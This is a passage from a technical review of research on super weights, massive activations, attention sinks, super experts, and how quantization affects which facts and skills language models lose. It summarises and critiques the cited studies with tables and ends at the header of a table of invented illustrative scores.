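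LAMBADA still stands out, probably in large part because of its format. A multiple-choice test compares only the listed answers, so the right one can score highest even if the model gives all of them very low probabilities. On LAMBADA, the right word must be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, including the stopwords that have just become more probable. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge falls below chance, perhaps because simple word-matching programs get its questions wrong, so a model that relies on superficial cues tends to choose wrong answers.

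To measure how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight at zero but restored the activation at the layer where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. However, the restored model's scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande exactly match the intact model's. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence, since the restored model scores only 12.79 on LAMBADA. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

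Perplexity recovered even less, falling from 1,211 to 721. On the logarithmic scale used in training, this closes only about a tenth of the gap to the intact model. The massive activation therefore explains only part of the damage. Some of the rest may come from other tokens, because the super weight multiplies hidden number 7003 for every token, not just the first.

### Clipping every outlier except the super weight

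Clipping a super weight should do unusual harm, because the resulting error is multiplied by a very large input. Yu and colleagues therefore designed a four-bit quantizer that clips every weight beyond a chosen number of standard deviations, rounds the whole matrix on the resulting finer grid, and then restores the super weight in 16 bits. They chose the clipping limit that gave the smallest reconstruction error on 500 WikiText examples.

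The method is meant for large blocks, which need less storage for scales. With ordinary round-to-nearest, Llama-7B's average score fell from 69.59 with blocks of 8 by 8 weights to 66.19 with blocks of 64 by 64. With the super weight restored and the other outliers clipped, the score fell less as blocks grew. The paper describes this difference inconsistently, once as "much greater robustness" and once as scaling "slightly more gracefully".

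The result suggests that a model can tolerate having nearly all its outliers clipped if the quantizer preserves the super weight. It does not show how much of the improvement comes from restoring the super weight, because ordinary round-to-nearest neither clips nor restores anything. To separate the effect of clipping from the effect of restoring the super weight, the experimenters would also need to clip the super weight and leave it clipped.

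Llama-7B's performance does not depend on the exact value of its super weight. Yu and colleagues multiplied the weight by factors from 0 to 3, and the best factor raised the model's average score from 70.12 to 70.51. In three other models, the gain was 0.1 points or less. These gains could be chance, because the researchers chose the factor on the same tests that they report. But the models worked as well with an altered super weight as with the original, so an ordinary rounding error in a super weight may do little harm, unlike clipping it severely or setting it to zero.

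Two earlier quantizers protected super weights without searching for them. AWQ multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, which reduces its relative rounding error. Kim and colleagues' method keeps 0.05% of weights in 16 bits, and these always included the super weights.

When Yu and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to eight bits, they treated the massive activation similarly, replacing it with the median before rounding and restoring it afterwards. In three Llama models, this gave 71% to 83% of the improvement from SmoothQuant, a method that rescales every channel. In Mistral-7B, it closed only 14% to 25% of the gap to the unquantized model.

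### Which models have super weights

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal experiment in ten models. For five models they used coordinates that they attribute to Yu and colleagues, and for the other five they chose the two largest down-projection weights:

| Model | Choice of weights | Number zeroed | WikiText perplexity | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
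| OLMo-7B | published | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | published | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | published | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | published | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | largest | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | largest | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | largest | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
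| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | largest | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | largest | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first five rows confirm the original finding. The source of the Llama-3-8B coordinates is unclear, because neither the directory in the 2024 paper nor Apple's copy of it lists that model.

OLMo-7B also shows how much the measured damage depends on the test. Its perplexity rose more than four-thousandfold, but it kept almost three quarters of its margin over guessing on ARC-Easy. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the retained accuracy to the model's larger capacity. They also zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, and ARC-Easy only requires the model to rank a few given answers.

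A search by size can miss super weights, so the models in the last five rows may still have them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for spikes in one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, and found four super weights in the second layer, all in column 1417. When they zeroed these weights and asked the model to solve 3*x* + 7 = 25, it repeated fragments of words. It still solved the equation when they removed random weights instead.

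Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced Llama-3.2-1B's massive activations to the same column. They found that massive activations come mainly from three columns in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from two in a DeepSeek model built from Llama-3.1-8B. Since fine-tuning seems to leave super weights in place, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probably uses the same two columns.

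At least two of the five models, and probably three, therefore form massive activations the way super weights form them in other models. No one has shown that zeroing a few of the weights involved makes the Qwen and DeepSeek models collapse. A model that uses several columns to form these activations may also depend less on any single weight. The question remains open for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B.

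A spike doesn't prove that a weight is critical. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes every time. The next most consistent position did so in 63% of samples. But zeroing just two weights makes the model collapse, and Yu and colleagues list only those two.

### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only these critical weights could efficiently teach OLMo-1B a new task. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights and froze the rest, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Also training each weight's immediate neighbours, for up to 36,864 weights in total, did not help.

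Other ways of training the down-projections improved accuracy. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights raised it to 64.18%, and training a compact correction to the whole matrices raised it to 68.77%. Each of these comparisons used a single run.

The paper's methods section describes the trained weights as the largest by magnitude, but its limitations section describes them as the published super weights. The directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so sets of 100 or more must consist almost entirely of other large weights. The failure is therefore better evidence about large weights in general than about super weights.

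Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to uncoordinated changes in weights to which the loss is unusually sensitive. More than a third of the trained weights changed by over 10%, while the surrounding weights stayed fixed. A model can depend on a weight that is a poor place to add new knowledge, so we can't infer from the failure what the weights already stored.

### Super experts

Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has dozens or hundreds of feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Su and colleagues looked for what they call super experts, whose down-projections produce extreme outputs in the layers where massive activations form. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts, one in each of three consecutive early layers, and each adds to the massive activation. The researchers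 found the same three with English, Chinese, mathematical and programming text, and in four versions of the model from different stages of training.

When Su and colleagues made the model skip its super experts, the average score on nine tests fell from 70.22 to 55.00. Skipping three random experts left it at 70.36. They conclude that super experts are especially important for mathematical reasoning, because scores fell most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K, while it earns 25% or 50% on most of the other tests. After the same correction as before, each of the three models lost more on at least one multiple-choice test:

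| Model | Super experts | WikiText perplexity | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on a multiple-choice test | The same loss, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 53% | 34% (HellaSwag) | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 74% | 37% (ARC-Challenge) | 80% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 58% | 25% (Winogrande) | 73% |

The losses still differ after correcting for guessing. On ARC-Easy, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost only about 6% of its margin over guessing. Even so, the scores do not show a loss specific to mathematics.

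Tests with long answers can exaggerate the damage from removing weights, because one repetitive loop can ruin an answer thousands of words long without much effect on average next-word prediction. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers. Without its ten super experts, its score on the MATH-500 problems fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, although its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Its outputs repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. It scored 5% on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, so it probably often failed to give any answer.

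Large spikes in the last layer had little effect on the model. Skipping three experts that produce them in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, because these experts act after the massive activations have formed and been used.

In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a study for the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) tested whether single weights inside experts are just as critical. Every mixture-of-experts model in the study had matching spikes, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently when Wesel zeroed the corresponding weights. Qwen3's three super weights are in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. The two studies are compatible, since removing a whole expert from Mixtral damaged the model without causing an extreme rise in its perplexity.

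Wesel also found that one prompt is not always enough to locate a super weight. Some spikes appeared with the prompt in Apple's published code but disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts. It is unknown why Qwen3 differs from the others. Wesel suspects the cause is the rule that spreads work among experts during training, but did not test this. Qwen3 applies that rule to a larger batch of text at a time, which allows the experts to specialize more.

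Without its super weights, Qwen3 still scored above chance on MMLU, even though its chat replies were nonsense. Wesel compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so an answer counted as correct if the right letter was the most probable of the four, even if all four were unlikely.

The two studies point to different roles for the super weights. Su and colleagues propose that these weights help the model recognize where a text should end. In Llama-3.2-1B, the features most closely associated with them were active at an end-of-document marker, and damaged models repeated themselves until the length limit. Wesel observed the opposite in Qwen3. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its message immediately, and the end-of-message marker became 16 percentage points more likely. A single role in ending texts is hard to reconcile with both results. The features may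 respond to the end-of-document marker only because it separates texts, since massive activations tend to form on first tokens and separators regardless of their meaning.

### How massive activations form

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces how massive activations appear and disappear across a model's layers. One or two early feed-forward layers add very large values to a few channels, and the residual stream carries them forward. Near the end, one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the main increase occurs in the second layer and the main cancellation in the second-to-last. This fits An and colleagues' finding that the model's extreme weights lie mainly in the second layer and the last two layers.

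A feed-forward layer can produce such values because it multiplies the outputs of the gate and the up-projection. If both respond to the same pattern in the input **x**, their product grows with the square of that pattern. For Llama-2-7B, the paper approximates output channel *k* as

y<sub>k</sub> ≈ λ<sub>k</sub> (**s**<sup>⊤</sup>**x**)²,

where **s** is a direction that all the affected channels share and λ<sub>k</sub> is the strength of channel *k*. Doubling the input's component along **s** quadruples the output. This also explains why the affected channels always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

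The first token points along **s** because it can attend only to itself, which means attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. In the seven models tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of vocabulary items caused massive activations when they came first, whatever their meaning.

Mao and colleagues found that this approximation fits only one of six models well, because it assumes that the nonlinear function σ leaves the gate's output nearly unchanged. They propose a different account, in which a single input channel acts as a switch. If channel *i* has a very large value *x*, the output approaches

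*x*² Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> **ω**<sub>j</sub>,

where **ω**<sub>j</sub> is column *j* of the down-projection, scaled to length 1. The coefficient α<sub>j</sub> is the product of three numbers: the gate weight and the up-projection weight that connect channel *i* to hidden number *j*, and the length of column *j*. If the gate weight is negative, α<sub>j</sub> is zero. In some models the switch works in the negative direction, and the signs reverse.

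In Llama-3.2-1B, channel 894 triggers massive activations. In an example text, its value was 8.8 on the first token, while every other channel stayed below 2 in magnitude. Column 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients for this channel, so the output is almost a copy of that column. The column contains all four super weights that Su and colleagues found. When the researchers fed the layer random inputs, it produced massive activations if the largest value was in channel 894, but not if it was in channel 0 or 1742.

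*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) describes an earlier step. In Qwen3-4B, the normalization before the critical feed-forward layer amplifies the first token more than the others, because that token is strongest in channels with large learned scaling factors. The super weight is therefore the last in a series of multiplications, and its effect depends on the normalization factors, the gate and the up-projection as much as on its own size. This helps explain why the largest weight in a model can be irrelevant.

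The size of a massive activation is a poor guide to the model's quality. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports on seven-billion-weight models trained from scratch. In the standard setup, with 100 billion tokens of training text, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and perplexity was slightly worse, at 10.4. With twice as much training text, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and perplexity improved to 9.5. A model built only from attention layers still reached 637, so massive activations don't require gated feed-forward layers. None of these studies explains why training settles on one particular channel.

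### What massive activations do, and the dispute over attention sinks

A massive activation changes the input that the next attention layer receives for a token, mainly through the rescaling that Qiu and colleagues describe. In LLaMA2-7B, before the learned scaling factors apply, normalization reduces a massive activation of 2,600 to about 64 and an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.005. On a token without a massive activation, normalization would change the same ordinary value to near 1.

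After normalization, first tokens from different texts look almost identical. Su and colleagues found that the first token's queries, keys and values in Llama-2-7B were much smaller than those of other tokens. Although the first token's key is small, it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so the first token attracts most of their attention. Heads read little from this attention sink because its values are small.

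Researchers disagree about whether super weights are necessary for attention sinks. Yu and colleagues found that the sinks persisted after they removed the super weights, even though the model no longer worked. Su and colleagues found that skipping Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts reduced attention to the first token by around 90% or more. Attention to the first token also fell when Wesel zeroed only the three super weights in those experts.

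The difference may come from how much of the massive activation remained. Skipping all three super experts eliminated it, whereas zeroing Llama-7B's super weight left a quarter. In the LLaMA2-7B example, a quarter of 2,600 is 650. Normalization would still turn that into about 64 and shrink ordinary values to 0.02. The attention layer would therefore receive nearly the same input for the first token, and the sink would remain. If this is right, the loss of attention sinks cannot explain why Llama-7B collapses.

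Mao and colleagues tested the link by changing only channel 894 on the first token in Llama-3.2-1B. Setting the channel to −7.5 or lower cut the first token's share of attention in the next layer from its normal 89% to about 46%. At −25, they confirmed that the massive activations had disappeared. At −2.5 or higher, including zero, the share stayed near 89%. The attention sink therefore does not depend on the channel's usual high value, although a strongly negative value can suppress it.

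Models trained from the start without massive activations can still form attention sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, one change to the normalization layers reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while the share of attention heads' activity classed as sinks fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%. Another change reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink share to 61.0%. Both models had a perplexity of 10.0, close to the standard model's 10.1.

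Weakening the effect in a finished model can slightly improve its benchmark scores. Shi and colleagues masked some of the channels that normalization amplifies most before they reach the attention layers. Without further training, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved from 53.77% to 54.32% on MMLU and from 86.69% to 87.54% on ARC-Challenge. These small gains suggest that the model can work without the first token's fixed pattern at full strength. Removing a super weight is a much harsher change, because every later layer was trained with the values it produces.

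## Which facts and skills a model loses when it is quantized

Removing a super weight worsens a model's performance on nearly every task. Ordinary four-bit quantization does much less harm, but does it unevenly. A quantized model may still name every capital city but no longer correctly identify someone's mother. This pattern does not by itself show that the lost facts were stored in the weights with the largest rounding errors.

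### Factual questions at eight and four bits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, compared three models with quantized versions of the same models. They used GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, a software library that rounds the weights as it loads them. Their first test has 9,696 questions about 26 kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency. The models answered these percentages correctly:

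| Model | Original | GPTQ, 8 bits | bitsandbytes, 8 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | bitsandbytes, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.25 | 63.22 | 63.01 | 60.10 | 60.60 | 60.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.08 | 73.03 | 73.06 | 25.20 | 70.61 | 70.33 |
| Llama3-8B | 77.62 | – | 76.95 | 71.39 | 71.83 | 72.19 |

The results label the GPTQ version of Llama3-8B as eight-bit, but the paper's list of models includes only a four-bit file, so the table shows it as four-bit.

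Eight-bit storage lowered scores by almost nothing. Four-bit storage lowered them by about three points for the Qwen models, with one exception, and by about six for Llama3-8B. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models in a family lose more, but their Qwen results barely support this. The smaller Qwen model lost slightly more than the larger one with AWQ and slightly less with bitsandbytes.

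The exception is the four-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost almost two thirds of its correct answers. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which calls the degradation modest. The version named 1% of people's mothers correctly, down from 59%, but still gave 92% of countries' languages, down from 96%. A fault in the first run is a more likely explanation than a selective loss of obscure facts, because the same version scored almost as well as the original on a second test.

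Even in the runs without such problems, some kinds of fact were more fragile than others. In Qwen2.5-7B at four bits, accuracy fell from 39% to 32–34% on people's mothers and from 45% to 39–41% on their fathers, but stayed at 100% on capital cities. Wang and colleagues observe that facts are more fragile in categories where the original model already makes mistakes. There are exceptions. Accuracy on Pokémon evolutions fell from 100% to as low as 89%, while accuracy on people's occupations hardly changed from 33%.

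### Two-step questions and late layers

The second test requires a model to combine two facts. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it must first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. Accuracy fell more on the first step. With AWQ, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 35.23% to 24.69% on the first step, from 40.45% to 35.61% on the second, and from 24.72% to 21.80% on the combined question.

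Quantization sometimes appeared to improve recall. The largest gain was in Llama3-8B, whose accuracy on the combined questions rose from 4.45% to 20.94% with GPTQ and 19.56% with AWQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise may help the model recall facts. But the bitsandbytes versions, which round the original file, scored only about 3%. The GPTQ and AWQ versions came from another publisher's files, and some difference between those files and the original, such as how they process the prompt, would explain the jump better than rounding does.

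The comparison of methods has a similar problem. With bitsandbytes, each Qwen model had the same three scores at four bits as at eight, to the second decimal. Rounding to four bits and rounding to eight would be unlikely to give identical scores, so the finding that bitsandbytes preserves two-step recall best needs checking.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the layers where the damage occurs. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, then counted the neurons in the quantized versions that scored higher than the original model's 300th-best feed-forward neuron. The counts fell most in the last layers. They also added up the scores in each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, these totals fell most steeply in the final two layers. In Llama3-8B, they fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the final layers contributed more than they had before quantization.

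They conclude that quantization degrades information stored in late layers, but the measurement cannot establish this because a late layer's contribution depends on its input, which rounding errors in earlier layers have already changed. Quantizing only the early layers, and then only the late ones, would separate the two causes. The method also assumes that particular neurons store particular facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li et al., 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes this as one of several hypotheses. Others emphasize attention or the connections between components.

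### Closed-book answers with rounded activations and weights

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, examined which individual answers models lose. In their main experiments, they rounded the activations entering every linear layer to four bits and left the weights at 16 bits. Before rounding, they rotated the activations to spread out outliers, and they chose the clipping limit that gave the lowest perplexity. Each model then answered 1,000 closed-book questions from each of two factual question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

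Some further runs also store the weights in four bits, using GPTQ with one scale per row. These runs bear most directly on weight quantization:

| Model | Original perplexity | Activations rounded | Weights rounded too | Original TriviaQA accuracy | Points lost, activations rounded | Points lost, weights rounded too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.36 | 8.74 | 56.2% | 5.9 | 13.3 |
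| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 | 10.86 | 11.25 | 35.5% | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 | 8.67 | 8.90 | 47.3% | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 | 9.27 | 9.53 | 53.4% | 7.5 | 9.3 |

Adding four-bit weights to rounded activations lowered Llama-3.2-3B's TriviaQA score by a further 7.4 points, more than doubling the drop, but raised its perplexity by only 0.38. The other models lost a further 1.8 to 3.5 points, and the smallest of these losses could be chance because the test had only 1,000 questions. Four-bit weights alone might lower Llama-3.2-3B's score by a different amount, because the two kinds of rounding error could reinforce each other. Sathyanarayanan and Xu report no TriviaQA score for four-bit weights with unrounded activations.

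In 33 of 34 comparisons between quantization settings on the same model, the model lost more closed-book answers at the setting with the higher perplexity. However, perplexity was a poor predictor of how many answers a model would lose.

Outliers increased the losses when rotation left some of them in place. A common rotation program cannot handle the width of one input in Qwen3-4B, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu first rotated that input in separate blocks. Its crest factor remained about 7, whereas a full rotation reduced it to less than 4. Averaged over three random rotations, the model lost 11.2 points on TriviaQA with the partial rotation and 6.0 with the full one. The weights were exact in both cases, so outliers can reduce a model's factual accuracy without any change to the stored weights.

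### Rare facts disappear first

All four models answered the same questions, so the number of other models that answered a question correctly before quantization is a rough measure of how widely known that fact is. With activations rounded at the best setting, three of the models lost 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6–9% of those that all three others gave. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 43% and 19%, though the first figure is imprecise because it is based on only 18 answers.

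Models lost more of the facts that few other models knew, even after accounting for how confident they were before quantization. Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked confidence because a model that is the only one to answer a question correctly may have been unsure and gotten lucky, and a slight disturbance would then be enough to change its answer. They measured how much probability each original model gave to the correct answer. Among answers with similar probabilities, the models lost 38–56% of those that no other model knew, compared with 9–12% of those that all the others knew. In a statistical model that included both this probability and the number of other models that knew the fact, each additional model cut the odds of losing it by slightly more than half, while the probability added little.

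This makes luck a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The confidence measure separated correct from incorrect answers only moderately well (0.70 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a better measure might account for more of the difference. The number of models that get a fact right is also only a proxy for how often the fact appeared in their training text.

At its best setting, each model lost between 139 and 164 correct answers and gained between 44 and 58. Sathyanarayanan and Xu take the imbalance as a sign that rounding removes knowledge instead of reshuffling answers. But an open question has very few correct answers and many wrong ones, so random changes to the model would also make more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

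### Noise of the same size

To find out whether rounding is especially harmful to rare facts, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with two artificial errors. The first keeps the size of every individual error but chooses its sign at random. The second is Gaussian noise with the same total power (the sum of the squared errors). They ran this test on rotated activations without clipping and counted the correct answers that each model lost:

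| Error added to the activations | Llama-3.2-3B, of 777 correct answers | Qwen3-1.7B, of 499 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 227 | 211 |
| Same sizes, random signs | 242 | 226 |
| Gaussian noise | 506 | 247 |

Random signs did about as much harm as the real error. Gaussian noise did more harm, especially in Llama-3.2-3B, where it more than doubled the number of lost answers at nearly the same perplexity (8.94 compared with 8.84). The distribution of the error across the activations therefore affects factual recall, even when perplexity hardly changes.

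In Llama-3.2-3B, Gaussian noise also removed little-known facts first. These facts are evidently fragile under any disturbance of this kind, and they remain fragile after rotation has spread the outliers, so their loss is not evidence that the model stored them in outlier weights. In a memory like the one Garcia and colleagues analyze, the correct answer for a rare fact may score only slightly higher than wrong answers, so a small disturbance would lose the fact wherever it is stored.

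Large weights could still have a special role, because the control disturbs only the activations. A direct test would give each weight an error the size of its rounding error but with a random sign, first in all weights together, then in outliers and ordinary weights separately. If errors in the outliers removed particular facts that equally harmful errors in ordinary weights left intact, that would be evidence of a connection between the outliers and those facts.

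When a model's inputs are not rotated, outliers cause many small activations to round to zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, this seems to harm recall more than ordinary rounding noise does. An unrotated six-bit version lost 23.0 points on TriviaQA, while a rotated four-bit version with slightly lower perplexity lost 11.7. The other three models showed no such gap.

### Erased or harder to reach

A quantized model can answer a question wrongly even though its weights still store the fact. Rounding only the activations leaves every weight unchanged, so any fact the model stops recalling must still be in the weights. The model recalls it again when the activations return to full precision.

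Once a model's weights are rounded, nobody can recover their original values from the quantized file alone. A fact spread over many weights could still survive, but too weakly for the model to produce the correct answer.

Unquantized models already store many facts they cannot readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that fact. They counted it as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played.

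GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning in writing. These models encoded common and rare facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning in writing let models recall 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

The definitions account for some of this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model passes all four others. The original passage may also contain clues, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. Still, the difference between common and rare facts suggests that many rare facts are hard for the model to recall before quantization.

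O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found something similar after further training. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as a metal that melts when it cools. In 54 cases, the model later failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in the median case, a sentence stating the fact kept 69% of the log-probability gain from when the model learned it. A model can therefore fail every question about a fact and still retain a measurable trace of it, though this is only an analogy for quantization, because further training changes weights differently from rounding.

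Neither study tested quantized models, but both methods would work on them. An experimenter could select facts a model stops recalling when quantized to four bits, then give the quantized model the original passage, offer it a choice of answers, or measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer. If the model still did well on these easier tests, quantization would have made the facts harder to recall. If it did no better than a model that had never learned the facts, they would probably be gone.

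### How much knowledge fits in four bits

A model can't store more information than its file can hold, so at four bits per weight it can store at most four bits of information per weight, plus the small amount its scales add. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how close models come to such limits. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They drew nearly all of each person's details at random from fixed lists, so they could calculate how much information each detail contains. For example, a university chosen from a list of 300 contains about 8.2 bits.

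"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, based on how accurately trained models reproduced facts from their training data. Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach this capacity, and with 100 exposures they stored about one bit per weight. Quantizing the trained weights to eight bits with GPTQ left the capacity unchanged, but quantizing them to four bits lowered it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

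Four-bit weights have room for two bits of knowledge each, so lack of space does not explain this loss. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that preserving more knowledge at four bits may require quantization during training. Their models were an extreme case because they were trained only on facts, until they could hold no more. The ordinary models that Wang and colleagues tested lost only 3–8% of their correct answers at four bits, apart from the version that collapsed. The 0.7 figure comes from one program and is based on what the models could reproduce, so it does not show whether the missing facts were erased or just inaccessible.

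Later estimates of capacity are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate the size of closed models, cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. A model storing that much would lose information when quantized to three bits per weight, however good the quantizer.

The eight-bit result also limits how much knowledge outlier weights could hold. If 1% of the weights are outliers and each takes eight bits, their values can contain at most 0.08 bits per weight of the whole model. Their positions could add about the same amount. Together that is about 8% of the two bits per weight that the model stores, so at least nine tenths of its knowledge must depend on the ordinary weights. A model with spare capacity could still store an occasional fact in an outlier.

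Two other observations suggest that the knowledge is widely distributed. Models without any feed-forward layers still stored nearly two bits per weight after enough training, so attention matrices can hold facts too. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of a model near its capacity, the model could lose much more than that layer's proportional share of its knowledge, which they compare to a combination lock. They left the full results of this test out of the paper.

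### Reasoning and reading compared with recall

Researchers disagree about whether quantization harms factual recall more than other abilities. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Stratified Knowledge in Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) first tested OPT models at 384 GPTQ settings and concluded that recalling facts is more sensitive to the number of bits than applying knowledge is. In a later version of the paper, they tested the newer Qwen3 and Llama-3 models at 293 settings, divided the tasks into three groups, and found that reasoning was the most sensitive.

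The later version fits this formula to each group:

−ln(accuracy) = A · N<sup>α</sup> · (log₂B)<sup>β</sup> · (log₂C)<sup>γ</sup> · G<sup>δ</sup>,

where accuracy is an adjusted score, N is the number of weights, B the number of bits per weight, C the number of calibration samples and G the group size. A more negative β means that removing bits does more harm. For Qwen3, β was −0.964 for recall and −1.356 for reasoning. If a model scored 60% on both at four bits, the formula would predict about 53% on recall and 50% on reasoning at three bits. For Llama-3, the values were −1.596 and −1.645, too close to show a meaningful difference. The ranking therefore depends on the models and tests that researchers choose.

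At two bits, Qwen3 models with fewer than two billion weights failed at everything. In models with at least four billion, reasoning failed at every setting, but factual recall survived if the groups were small and the calibration sample was large enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning is fragile because errors accumulate over many steps, while recall requires a single lookup. Small groups reduce rounding error with or without outliers, so this result does not show that outliers were the cause.

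Reasoning models lose relatively little at higher precision. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports that four-bit GPTQ weights lowered one model's average score from 74.49 to 72.73. Three-bit weights lowered the tested models' scores by 3.2 to 6.8 points.

Quantization seems to harm a model's ability to recall an answer more than its ability to find one in a supplied text. With both weights and activations at four bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost 24% of its TriviaQA score but only 4% of its score on CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer. The other models in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's study showed the same contrast. CoQA gives partial credit and TriviaQA does not, which may exaggerate the difference. On a set of questions about long documents, however, Qwen3-4B lost about a fifth of its score, about the same proportion as on TriviaQA.

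Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tested four-bit weights with exact activations on lists of random token pairs. The model is given 16 pairs, then the first token of one pair, and must supply the second. Stored facts cannot help, because the pairs are random. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 46.4% in Qwen3-4B and by about two points in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-1.7B it rose from 44.2% to 49.3%, an increase they cannot explain. With AWQ, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 38.3%.

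Four-bit weights can therefore make a model worse at using its prompt even when no stored knowledge is involved. This could account for some of the lost TriviaQA answers, because that test's prompt includes five example questions that show the model what to do. The small losses on CoQA suggest it accounts for only a few.

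## Whether outlier weights hold particular facts or skills

Four-bit rounding changes nearly every weight in a model at once, so the facts a quantized model loses don't reveal which weights held them. To find out what outlier weights hold, an experimenter has to alter only those weights.

### Two hypotheses and their predictions

One hypothesis is that outlier weights store particular facts or skills. Different outliers would then matter for different facts or skills. For example, removing one set might impair a model's answers about composers but not about capital cities, and removing another set might do the reverse.

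Outliers may instead support every task, for example by keeping activations in a range that later layers can use. Removing them would then hurt performance on all tasks, though not equally, because some tasks tolerate damage better than others.

This unequal damage makes the hypotheses hard to tell apart. If removing a model's outlier weights makes it fail questions about composers but not capitals, the outliers may have stored facts about composers, or those facts may be more fragile. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. They look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs ability A more than ability B and a different injury does the reverse, because one ability's greater fragility could not explain both results.

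The scores below are invented. They show the percentage of questions that a model might answer correctly after an experimenter removes one of two sets of outliers, A or B:

| Weights removed | Capitals, if outliers store content | Composers, if outliers store content | Capitals, if outliers give support | Composers, if outliers give support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
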